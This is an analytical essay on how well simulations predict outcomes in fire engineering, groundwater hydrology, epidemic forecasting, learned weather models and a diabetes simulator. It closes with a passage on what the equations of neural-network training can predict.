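In July 2006, researchers set fire to a furnished living room in a 23-storey tower block in Dalmarnock, Glasgow. The room held a sofa, two desks with computers, three full bookcases and ordinary clutter. They lit a wastepaper basket between the sofa and a bookcase and tracked the fire with more than 270 temperature sensors. For about four and a half minutes, only the sofa burned. Then the bookcase caught, and five minutes after ignition the room reached flashover, the point at which nearly everything exposed in a room ignites almost at once.

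Rein, Torero and colleagues (2009), in *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test*, compared the fire with ten simulations by seven teams that used fire models professionally. The organisers asked for the most accurate forecast, without safety margins. They supplied the room's dimensions, 50 photographs, a description of every piece of furniture, and a laboratory measurement of the heat from an identical sofa, burned until a third of it was gone. Fire engineers rarely get this much information. The teams did not see the measurements from the flat, but they were not completely blind, because they had news reports and a short video of the fire filmed from outside.

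| How the modeller supplied the fire's growth | Flashover (seconds after ignition) | Highest average smoke temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 80 | 1150 |
| Predicted, apart from the first flames | 180 | 900 |
| Assumed | 180 | 610 |
| Assumed | 200 | 720 |
| Partly predicted | 290 | 500 |
| Partly predicted | 720 | 590 |
| Partly predicted | 840 | 690 |
| Partly predicted | 850 | 790 |
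| Partly predicted | 850 | 720 |
| Partly predicted | never | 200 |
| **Measured in the flat** | **300** | **750** |

One simulation came within ten seconds of the true flashover time, but its smoke was 250 degrees too cool. With ten predictions scattered this widely, one could easily be close by luck. Four others put flashover near 800 seconds, eight minutes after the real room flashed over. The organisers had told the teams that a window was broken at about that time, and the extra air probably triggered flashover in these simulations.

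The fire was fairly repeatable. The researchers burned a second flat with the same furniture but very different ventilation, and its time to flashover was within ten seconds of the first flat's. Eight of the ten simulations used the same program, and therefore the same fluid equations, but the teams disagreed about the inputs.

Those equations account for the mass, momentum and energy of the hot gas, but they need to be told how fast the burning furniture releases heat. Flames heat a surface, the surface gives off flammable vapour, the vapour burns, and the hot smoke under the ceiling heats everything else in the room. How quickly this loop runs depends on the foam, the fabric, the paper and how they are arranged. No established law gives the answer for a furnished room, so engineers often assume

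Q = α·t²

where Q is the rate of heat release, t the time since ignition and α a constant that they choose. Handbooks offer four standard values, under which a fire reaches about one megawatt after 600, 300, 150 or 75 seconds. The fluid equations can work out where the smoke goes for any α, but they can't tell the engineer which α this room has.

Later simulations reproduced the general course of the fire, after modellers had repeatedly compared them with the measurements and adjusted the inputs. Rein, Jahn and Torero (2011) report in *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One* that the simulated average temperature of the smoke layer then came within 10 to 50% of the measurements, and local temperatures within 20 to 200%. In most published tests of fire models, the modellers likewise already know the results, and most of these tests report reasonable agreement. The forecasts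 at Dalmarnock were far worse than those tests alone would have led a reader to expect.

Fire simulation is still useful. Rein and colleagues think the programs predict conditions away from the flames well when the user supplies the heat release, although they also mention a study of a hotel-room fire in which the predictions of ten models varied widely even with the measured heat release as an input. An engineer can also assume a severe fire and check whether people would have time to leave, much as reactor regulators assumed the worst about emergency cooling. The result applies to the assumed fire, so whether it is a safe guide depends on whether real fires are milder.

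### Groundwater models that fit and then fail

Groundwater has better equations than fire does. In one dimension, the standard form is

S·∂h/∂t = K·∂²h/∂x² + W

where h is the water level, S the ground's capacity to store water, K how easily water flows through it, and W the water added by rain or removed by pumping. The equation combines conservation of mass with Darcy's law of 1856, according to which water flows through the ground in proportion to the slope of the water level. But K differs by many orders of magnitude between clay and gravel, and boreholes sample it at only a few points.

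Hydrologists therefore usually infer K from the water levels, and the levels may not contain the answer. When they are steady, the left-hand side is zero and

∂²h/∂x² = −W/K

so the levels at fixed boundaries depend only on the ratio of W to K. Double both, and every well shows exactly the same level as before, yet the water moves twice as fast and a pollutant arrives in half the time. A model can match every well perfectly and be wrong by a factor of two about the thing the town wants to know. In this simple case, measuring how much water flows out would settle the matter. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, give three real cases in which calibration left more than one answer open.

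Before choosing constants for a groundwater model, the analyst must decide which layers exist, where the aquifer ends and where water enters and leaves. Hydrologists call this picture the conceptual model. In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft (2005) estimates from limited evidence that new data prove the picture wrong in 20 to 30% of analyses, and he calls these cases "surprises". The true share of wrong pictures could be higher, because nobody finds an error without collecting more data, or lower, if hydrologists remember and report surprises more often than uneventful cases.

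Good calibration offers little protection against a wrong picture of the groundwater system. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, warns that analysts can often calibrate a wrong picture adequately. In a 1988 exercise, graduate students modelled a system whose properties were largely known. *Revisiting “An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction” after 30 years* (2019) reports that how well a model fitted the data had no relation to how well it forecast. Running a model thousands of times with different constants doesn't help either, because every run uses the same picture. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, recommend developing several rival pictures side by side, partly because analysts who have built a large model around one picture are slow to give it up. They concede that no list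 of rivals can be complete.

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) go further and argue that nobody can verify such a model. By "verify" they mean proving the model true, not checking that a computer solves its equations correctly, which is how engineers use the word. A proof would require a closed system, in which every component is known to be right, but a model of nature always relies on inputs that nobody has fully measured. If its prediction fails, the analyst may be unable to tell which assumption was wrong. If it succeeds, another model might have done equally well, or two errors might have cancelled. Observations can still make a model more credible.

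Logically, this argument applies to car crashes as much as to aquifers, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that it applies to every scientific hypothesis. Engineers who validate a crash model claim only that it is accurate enough for a stated use. So the argument can't explain why people came to trust one kind of simulation and not the other. What Oreskes and colleagues say about practice is more useful. Hydrologists often calibrate a model on half of their data and test it on the other half. The model usually fails the test, so they adjust it again, which turns the test into more calibration. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared models' forecasts with events years later, and none of the models had predicted accurately.

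A roughly accurate forecast can hide errors in the model behind it. In 1965, hydrologists forecast how far irrigation would lower the water table in Nebraska's Blue River Basin by 1982, and the declines were about the size they predicted. But the US Geological Survey's *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time* explains that farmers had pumped far more water than the hydrologists expected. The model also underestimated both the water stored in the ground and the water drawn from other sources, such as streams, and these errors happened to offset the error in the pumping. With the true pumping figures, the model would have predicted a much larger decline than occurred.

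Townley (2025) estimates that computing performance has grown at least a millionfold, yet developing, testing and applying a groundwater model for a mine takes about as long as it did forty years ago. Townley attributes this to clients now expecting much more, so it is not direct evidence that missing knowledge was the bottleneck.

### Epidemics, where people react

The simplest equation for an epidemic is also mostly bookkeeping:

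dI/dt = β·I·(s/N) − γ·I

Here I is the number of infectious people, s the number who can still catch the disease, N the population, and γ the rate at which people stop being infectious. The difficult parameter is β, the rate at which an infectious person passes the disease on. It depends on both the virus and how often people meet, which they may change at any time.

A small error in β soon produces a large error in the forecast. Suppose nearly everyone can still catch the disease, β is 0.3 per day and γ is 0.2 per day. Infections then double about every week. If people cut their contacts by a tenth and the forecaster doesn't know it, the forecast is 23% too high after one week and more than twice the true number after four.

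Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models that forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States over 79 weeks. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Only two teams consistently forecast twenty weeks ahead for all the states, and their error at twenty weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period.

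Forecasts of COVID-19 cases did worse than forecasts of deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. At state level, only 7 of 22 teams beat a baseline that simply repeated the latest week's number, whereas 18 of the 28 models of deaths had beaten a similar baseline. When cases were surging, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time contained it less than half the time. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

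Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because most people who will die in the next two weeks have already caught the disease, and many already appear in the case counts. Next month's cases depend on contacts between people that have not happened yet. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports the same pattern from late 2020. Several models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead for deaths, but only over shorter periods for cases.

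People also react to the forecasts. If officials predict that hospitals will overflow, people may stay at home and the hospitals may cope. The forecast would then be wrong, but it may have been very useful. Cramer and colleagues mention this feedback as one of the challenges of forecasting, but they don't measure how much it contributed to the errors. New variants of the virus also changed β, so human behaviour doesn't explain all of the errors.

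Feedback alone does not rule out an equation, since fires and reactors have feedback too. A forecaster who knew exactly how the public would respond could, in principle, find a number that would still be right after people had read it. But the public's response changes over time. The same death toll that emptied the streets in April may hardly change anyone's plans in November, because people are tired, vaccinated or no longer trust the forecasts, so a formula fitted to the spring may not hold by then.

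### What a judge can look for

Someone who can't assess the equations can still check whether several teams have predicted the same event without seeing the result. If their answers differ tenfold, as the flashover times did, most of them must be badly wrong, even if it's unclear which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because teams often share programs and assumptions. The COVID-19 models, for example, tended to err in the same direction when deaths were rising.

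Another check is where the constants came from. Needing new constants for each case is acceptable if they can be measured separately from the outcome being predicted. A carmaker has to measure each new grade of steel, but does so on a small sample before the crash. A hydrologist infers K at each new site from the same water levels that the model has to reproduce. If every site needs this treatment, a model's success at one site is weak evidence that it will work at the next.

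The most direct evidence is a forecast recorded in advance and later compared with events. A model's close fit to the past is weak evidence if the model then misses the future. The comparison should include a crude rule, such as "next week will be like this week", because a model that predicts no better than the rule has added nothing. When the forecast was right, somebody should check whether the inputs were right too, as the Geological Survey did for the Blue River.

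These signs show that a prediction is unreliable, but not that laws are missing. The laser fusion codes solved established equations and still wrongly predicted ignition. Physicists then kept firing the same laser at similar capsules, so what they learned about one shot's flaws helped with the next. Hydrologists have less of this advantage, because they learn much less about the layers under one valley from studying those under another.

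### Were the equations really the cause?

Comparing crashes and wings with fires and epidemics can't settle whether known equations made the difference, because whoever chooses the examples already knows how each field turned out. A fair test would take a list of dangerous technologies from around 1970, sort them by how well their governing equations were known at the time, and only then look at which became safer faster.

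Groundwater shows how much the classification of fields matters. By 1970, Darcy's law was more than a century old, and the equation gave the water level directly, which is often the quantity of interest. Someone classifying fields fairly at that time would have put groundwater among those with known equations, and its poor forecasts would then count against even the weak form of the claim. The claim survives if we also require that the fitted parts can be measured separately and that the results carry over to the next case. That requirement seems to me to fit these cases, but we added it after seeing their outcomes, so only new cases can test it.

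The fields where simulation did well had other advantages too. Carmakers already crash real cars in tests, sell each design in large numbers, and face regulators and lawsuits if it fails. The reactor programme could afford its own test reactor. A groundwater consultant usually has one site, one client and a forecast that nobody can check for decades. Rein and colleagues point out that large fire tests are too expensive to repeat as often as statistics would require. Epidemiologists can't start an outbreak to test a model. Differences in testing, funding and liability could therefore explain much of the contrast.

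These advantages are hard to separate from the equations, because both partly result from the same cause. Steel of a given grade behaves the same way in every car, so a law describing it is worth finding and easy to test.

Comparisons within a single field avoid some of this problem. The same aircraft makers, with the same budgets, wind tunnels and regulators, produce good calculations of cruising flight and poor ones of stall. The same public health effort, in the same country and pandemic, forecast deaths better than cases. Money and liability can't explain those differences, and in both examples the predictions were worse where they depended more on an uncertain fitted part of the model. This is better evidence than the contrast between fields, but it concerns the accuracy of predictions, not how fast anything became safer.

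The reactor case suggests that testing limits how fast safety work can go, because reactor engineers had the equations, the money and strict regulators, and still had to wait years for large experiments.

### Getting safer without equations

Some safety work has moved quickly without governing equations for the problem it addressed. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped, but the warning had not spread beyond their company. Within weeks of the crash, the American aviation regulator gave airlines about a year to fit a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1976 NASA opened a confidential system through which crews could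 report near misses to the whole industry.

A larger effort began in the late 1990s, when American airlines, manufacturers and regulators started to study accident records together and choose remedies for the most common causes. By the regulator's count, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Aviation is only a partial example of improving safety without known equations, because aircraft design relies heavily on them, but no equation predicts crew errors such as misreading an instruction.

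Clinical trials are a clearer case. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to precede sudden death. A simulation built on the accepted theory, that suppressing these beats would prevent deaths, would have predicted that the drugs helped. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The trial started enrolling in 1987, and its monitors halted this part in 1989.

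Trials can be even faster. During the same pandemic in which case forecasts failed, the British RECOVERY trial began enrolling hospital patients in March 2020. By mid-June it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The researchers did not need to predict the epidemic or model the immune system to find this out.

Trials and accident investigations both need conditions that simulation does not. A trial needs many similar patients and results that appear soon. Accident investigators need accidents, or at least near misses, and a society that can bear the losses while they learn. Engineers in 1971 could not have used either method to find out whether emergency cooling water would reach the core of a full-size reactor, because nobody was willing to wait for enough reactors to fail.

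## Judging models learned from data: weather forecasting and simulated patients

Weather forecasters now have two kinds of model, one that solves the equations of the atmosphere and one that has learned from decades of past weather. The learned model contains no equations of motion, yet it forecasts better in most recent comparisons. The learned model's success is the most serious challenge to the strong form of the claim, that simulation cannot speed up safety learning where governing equations are missing.

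### One day per decade

Around 1900, the meteorologists Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating future weather from the observed state of the atmosphere and the laws of physics. A modern model solves the equations for the motion, mass and energy of the air at about half a billion points per time step (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015, *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*). Thunderstorms, cloud droplets and friction at the ground involve scales too small for this grid, so the model represents them with fitted approximations.

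For forecasts three to ten days ahead, the useful range has grown by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading physics-based system, aimed from the start to forecast up to ten days ahead. WMO's *Weather and Climate Forecasting* dates the centre's first success at that range to February 2010.

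Bauer and colleagues attribute the improvement in weather forecasts to better versions of the models' fitted parts, better estimates of the starting state, and ensembles. An ensemble is a set of perhaps fifty forecasts from slightly different starting states, and the share that contain a storm gives the storm's probability. Forecasters could also tell quickly whether a change had helped, because the real weather arrives within days. A centre that issues two global forecasts a day can make about 700 comparisons a year, whereas the LOFT reactor provided 44 experiments in about a decade.

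Frequent checking also helps to locate errors. ECMWF's six-day forecast for Europe on 15 February 2014 was poor, and analysts traced the problem to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast while keeping that region close to what actually happened, the error over Europe fell by about half.

### Stepping forward without the equations

Learned models train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. The usual one is ECMWF's ERA5, and most models use its data from 1979 onwards. Training fits a neural network M to

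x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t); θ)

where x is the state of the whole atmosphere (wind, temperature, pressure and so on at each grid point) and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The computer changes θ until the output is as close as possible to the state that the reanalysis gives six hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, it feeds the output back in as the next input, forty times. In the terms used for the falling softball, M is one large fitted part with no trusted theory around it.

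ECMWF trained its own learned model, AIFS, first on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and then on its more recent estimates of the state of the atmosphere, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation of forecasts of the South Asian monsoon. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that AIFS became operational in February 2025, with an ensemble version following in July, and that AIFS uses about a thousandth as much energy as a conventional system.

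Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones has some of the best published scores. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) compared it with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble across many variables, heights and lead times up to 15 days. The learned model was significantly better in 99.2% of the comparisons. At three days ahead, its advantage was equivalent to about 26 hours of lead time. Its five-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's centre were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the physics-based ensemble. They consider the gain comparable to the last decade of progress in conventional forecasting, and the first competitive learned models appeared only in 2022.

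The model's developers ran this comparison themselves, but they fixed the design before testing it. They also published the model's forecasts live from June 2025, so nobody could adjust those forecasts to fit the outcome. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) independently tested a closely related model on 41 cyclones from 2025. It located about 90% of them better than ECMWF's ensemble did, but underestimated their strongest winds.

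ECMWF has seen similar gains with AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports an advantage of around a day over the physics-based model in forecasting wind at 100 metres and sunlight reaching the ground. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports about 10% less error in wave height, again equivalent to an advantage of roughly a day.

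At individual weather stations, however, physics-based models sometimes still forecast better than learned ones. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's two systems at such stations, and the raw physics-based forecasts were better in all three regions at every lead time. After the statistical corrections that forecasters normally apply, the learned model was better in the tropics, but the physics-based model remained clearly better in the northern mid-latitudes under one of the two correction methods.

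### Did the physics come in through the data?

One reply is that learned weather models still depend on the equations, and that the neural network is a fast approximation of the physics model. ECMWF made ERA5 by running a physics model through the past and repeatedly correcting it with observations, using the equations to fill in the weather wherever nobody had measured it. Most learned models also start each forecast from an estimate made in the same way.

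The reanalysis was produced with a physics model, but a network that only summarised that model should not beat it by a day. Observations probably make the difference, because they keep correcting the reanalysis towards the real weather. A network trained on it therefore learns what the air did next, including in situations where the physics model tends to go wrong.

WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from an expert-compiled record of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. This record takes up only about 10 megabytes, compared with some 20 terabytes of reanalysis and similar data, but it made a large difference because the grid is too coarse to show a cyclone's peak winds. Alet and colleagues report that the model's three-day forecasts of those winds were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model, which solves the equations on a much finer grid.

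A more direct test is to train without any reanalysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP, trained only on measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. It starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of these measurements and now runs every day in real time. ECMWF calls the forecasts from earlier experiments skilful, but a skilful forecast can still be worse than the physics model's. Useful forecasts therefore do not seem to require equations even in the training data, though the best scores still come from systems whose training data was produced using them.

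Other fields can draw only limited lessons from the weather case, because nobody could have built ERA5 without the governing equations. A field that lacks equations would have to measure the full state of its system directly for decades, about as thoroughly as satellites and weather stations measure the atmosphere.

### Record heat

One might expect a model fitted to past weather to fail when conditions go outside the range of that weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang and others that seemed to confirm this. Three learned models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken and by how much, and the errors grew with the size of the record.

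But those models each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise an average error, which steers their forecasts away from extremes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C. If the local record is 40°C, this forecast does not predict a new record, although the chance of one is 50%. A fairer test would use the probability a model gives to a record, which requires an ensemble of forecasts.

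In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on land temperatures from 2022. Between 39 and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For the learned model WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16%, so many of its misses came from a bias that forecasters can remove. On a score that also penalises false alarms, the corrected ensemble still did worse than the learned model.

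Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year and also found them better at forecasting record heat and cold at almost every lead time. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that switching the dataset used as the truth can reverse a ranking. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), scoring only the extremes that happened tends to favour the physics model, which predicts extremes more often, while penalising false alarms more heavily favours the learned models.

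These are local records, though. London had never recorded 40°C before July 2022, but the training data contain many days that hot in other places. Good forecasts of local records therefore don't show that a model can predict an event more extreme than any in its training data.

### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that it does not appear in the records. The researchers created artificial gray swans by deleting strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned model.

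They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In the reanalysis, a pressure below 988 hectopascals corresponds roughly to a storm of Category 3 or above, and below 970 to Category 5, the highest. They prepared five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015 and trained five copies of the model on each. They tested the 25 models on the 20 Category 5 storms in the reanalysis from 2018 to 2023.

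| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms removed worldwide | Barely stronger than the strongest tropical storms left in the data |
| Category 3–5 storms removed from the western Pacific only | In that region, every storm strengthened, and many reached Category 5 |
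| Category 3–5 storms removed from the North Atlantic only | Similar success in that region |

The second row is a control. Removing the strong storms worldwide also removed a quarter of the data, but the control shows that having less data did not cause the failure.

A forecaster relying on the models trained without strong tropical storms would have missed the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Lee in September 2023, when its winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in one day. The models predicted that Lee would first weaken and then slowly recover, with its central pressure staying above 980 hectopascals throughout the five-day forecasts. They also predicted weakening when Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from storms already stronger than any in the training data.

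The models trained without strong storms were as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A forecasting centre could therefore have checked such a model every day for years without finding a fault until the first Category 5 storm.

The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help the model, probably because they have a different energy source. They draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water. Tropical storms from another ocean did help. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the model trained on all the data.

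Dubai's flood of April 2024 suggests that the same thing happens outside the laboratory. Up to 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, and the training data contained nothing above 33 millimetres there. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two learned models, AIFS and GraphCast, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, predicted less than 33. The training data included many similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more, and the evidence suggests that AIFS and GraphCast had learned from those. Sun and colleagues found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

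This was a familiar kind of storm in a new place, much like a new building made of familiar steel. An engineer can look up the range over which the steel has been tested, but nobody has an equally clear way to check whether the training data contain enough storms of the right kind.

The withheld-storm experiment used one fairly old model that gives single forecasts, so newer ensemble models might do better. Testing them the same way would require training them from scratch on altered data, which the group considered too expensive for GraphCast and AIFS. Until someone does this, the good results on local records offer little reassurance about a storm stronger than any on record.

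### Three hundred virtual patients

Weather is an imperfect counterexample because its equations are known, even though the learned models don't solve them. Nobody has comparable equations for the human body, but in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulation of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials for one purpose.

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose with a sensor, calculates a dose and delivers it with a pump. Too much insulin can be fatal, so developers have to test the dosing program before they try it on people.

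The simulator came from the universities of Virginia and Padova. In much simplified form, it keeps an account of glucose:

dG/dt = R + P − U − E

where G is the amount of glucose in the body, R the rate at which it arrives from food, P the liver's production, U the amount that the tissues use and E the amount lost through the kidneys. As with the epidemic equation, the bookkeeping is safe and the terms are not. How strongly insulin raises U, for example, differs from person to person, and no law supplies the figure. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* explains that the developers drew the constants from distributions describing real patients and so created 300 virtual ones: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They also simulated the errors of the sensor and the pump.

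The simulator can run a day of treatment in less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, which calls it a critical step in speeding up clinical progress on the artificial pancreas. The paper also stresses that good results on virtual patients do not guarantee good results on real ones. Simulation can rule out poor designs by exposing dosing programs that become unstable or fail in extreme situations, but human trials are still needed to show that a program is safe for patients.

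*In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the FDA's acceptance as limited to preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the body's response to insulin changes with the time of day, but in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Those versions could therefore give sound results for a single meal but doubtful ones for a whole day. The developers added the daily rhythm in the 2017 version, after calibrating it with measurements from people who ate test meals.

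The FDA could accept such a flawed model partly because it replaced animal testing. The simulator had to be at least as good a guide to human patients as an animal, a much lower standard than predicting what will happen to a particular patient. The next step was a small, medically supervised trial, where doctors could notice a wrong prediction within hours and treat the patient with sugar or insulin.

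### What can stand in for equations

The diabetes simulator refutes the strong form of the claim, because it sped up safety work in a field without established equations for the quantities that mattered. The weak form could still be true, but learned weather models show that success depends on more than solving the equations.

Both successes relied on plentiful measurements of the thing being predicted, and both kinds of prediction were soon checked against real outcomes. Hydrologists and fire engineers mostly lack these advantages. Forecasters of COVID-19 had frequent data and weekly checks but still did badly, because people's behaviour and the virus kept changing. The weather changes too, but air still responds to pressure and heat as it did in 1979. Data can therefore replace equations only if the past conditions they record still resemble those in which people will use the model.

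A rare disaster almost by definition fails to meet that condition, and frequent checking cannot make up for this because nearly all the checks fall on ordinary days. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to generate extreme storms to add to the training data, much as the fusion forecasters trained their network on simulated shots. This might work for cyclones, but it requires a model that people can trust beyond the historical record, so it still depends on the governing equations.

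Forecasters can also use both kinds of model together. Alet and colleagues found that their learned model tends to make different mistakes from the physics-based ones. Adding it to the combination of models that American hurricane forecasters use improved the predicted tracks by 28% on average and the predicted wind speeds by 6%. At long lead times, the older combination still predicted wind speed better than the learned model alone. If the two kinds of model give sharply different predictions for an approaching storm, forecasters at least have a reason to look more closely. A field without governing equations has no such independent model for comparison and no trustworthy way to simulate the disasters missing from its data.

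## Applying the questions to machine learning: what can be predicted about training

Weather forecasters can compare a learned model with one that solves equations physicists worked out long ago. Machine learning researchers seem to be in an even better position, because programmers wrote the equations that govern a neural network's training and nobody had to discover them.

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. What it computes depends on its adjustable numbers, the parameters, written together as θ. Training starts from random values and repeats one update:

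θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·∇L(θ(t))

L is the loss, which measures the network's error on the training data. The gradient, ∇L, gives for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Suppose there is only one parameter, θ, and L = (θ − 3)², so the gradient is 2(θ − 3). If θ starts at 1 and η is 0.1, the gradient is −4, the new θ is 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Training a large language model does this for hundreds of billions of parameters at once, over trillions of tokens. Practical methods use refined versions of this update that are just as explicit.

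Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the "equations of motion" are visible in deep learning. Researchers know the network's structure, the data, the loss and the update rule, and can record every parameter and gradient at every step. Reactor engineers never had such complete measurements of the water in a downcomer. In their account, the obstacle is complexity rather than a lack of access. The parameters all affect one another, the outcome depends on many settings, and the data have no simple description, even though anyone with access can read every example.

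### Simulating a training run means performing it

Carmakers gain from simulating crashes because a computer run costs less than a wrecked car. A full simulation of training has no such advantage, because a program that computes every parameter after every update is the training program itself. It needs the same number of operations and the same electricity. It also produces the same finished model, so it can't be used to avoid creating a model that might be dangerous.

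In return, there is no gap between the equations and reality. A crash code can be wrong about steel, but a training run can't be wrong about itself. (Two runs of the same program may still drift apart slightly, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently.)

To predict a large training run with less compute than the run itself, we need either a smaller run that resembles it or a simpler law that predicts its results. Both rely on approximations and fitted constants, so we again have to ask over what range these have been tested.

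### Networks simple enough to solve

An ordinary layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear functions, what remains is a deep linear network:

f(x) = W_L · … · W_2 · W_1 · x

Such a network can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, but it is still complicated to train, because the layers' weights multiply one another. Simon and colleagues credit a 2014 analysis by Saxe and others with an exact solution. It assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, that the starting weights line up with the task, and that the steps are very small. The task then splits into separate patterns, each with a strength s. For two layers, the standard form is

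da/dt = 2a·(s − a)

where a is how much of the pattern the network has learned and t is training time in suitable units. The time it takes to learn half of a pattern is

t_half = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

where a₀ is the starting value of a. Take two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.001. The network has half learned the strong one at t ≈ 1.04 and the weak one at t ≈ 3.45. At the earlier time it has learned less than 1% of the weak pattern, so someone who stopped there might conclude that the network couldn't learn it.

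This prediction has no fitted constants. Real networks show a similar pattern, often learning simpler functions before complicated ones, but there is no comparable formula for when a language model will learn a particular skill.

Another way to simplify a network is to make it infinitely wide, with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Physicists derive the gas law PV = nRT for infinitely many molecules, and it works well for a real bottle of gas. For networks, the result depends on how quickly one shrinks the weights as the width grows. Under one choice, each weight barely moves during training, although the tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. The network then stays close to its straight-line approximation,

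f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting point. Training it becomes a form of linear regression, which statisticians know how to solve, and theorists can predict the error on new data accurately. But such "lazy" networks hardly change how they represent the data internally. Real networks do change this, and they often need less data than the lazy theory predicts.

Shrinking the final layer faster gives a "rich" limit, in which the internal representations change. This limit is closer to practice but much harder to solve. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three, and a multiplier on the output, chosen before training, determines which theory applies. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three neurons' directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, though the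 loss still fell.

Many theorists believe that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, much as a mesh of small elements approximates a sheet of steel. Nobody has yet stated this belief precisely or proved it.

### Settings that carry over to larger models

The most practical result of this work concerns the learning rate. If it is too low, training wastes computing time, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. Nobody can afford to try twenty learning rates on the largest model. Theorists therefore write

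η = η₀ · width^c

and use the infinite-width analysis to find the exponent c that keeps the network in the rich regime. Only η₀ needs fitting, and a small model is enough for that. With one common training method, c is −1 for the inner layers. If the best rate at a width of 256 is 0.004, the rule gives 0.000125 at a width of 8,192, which is 32 times as wide.

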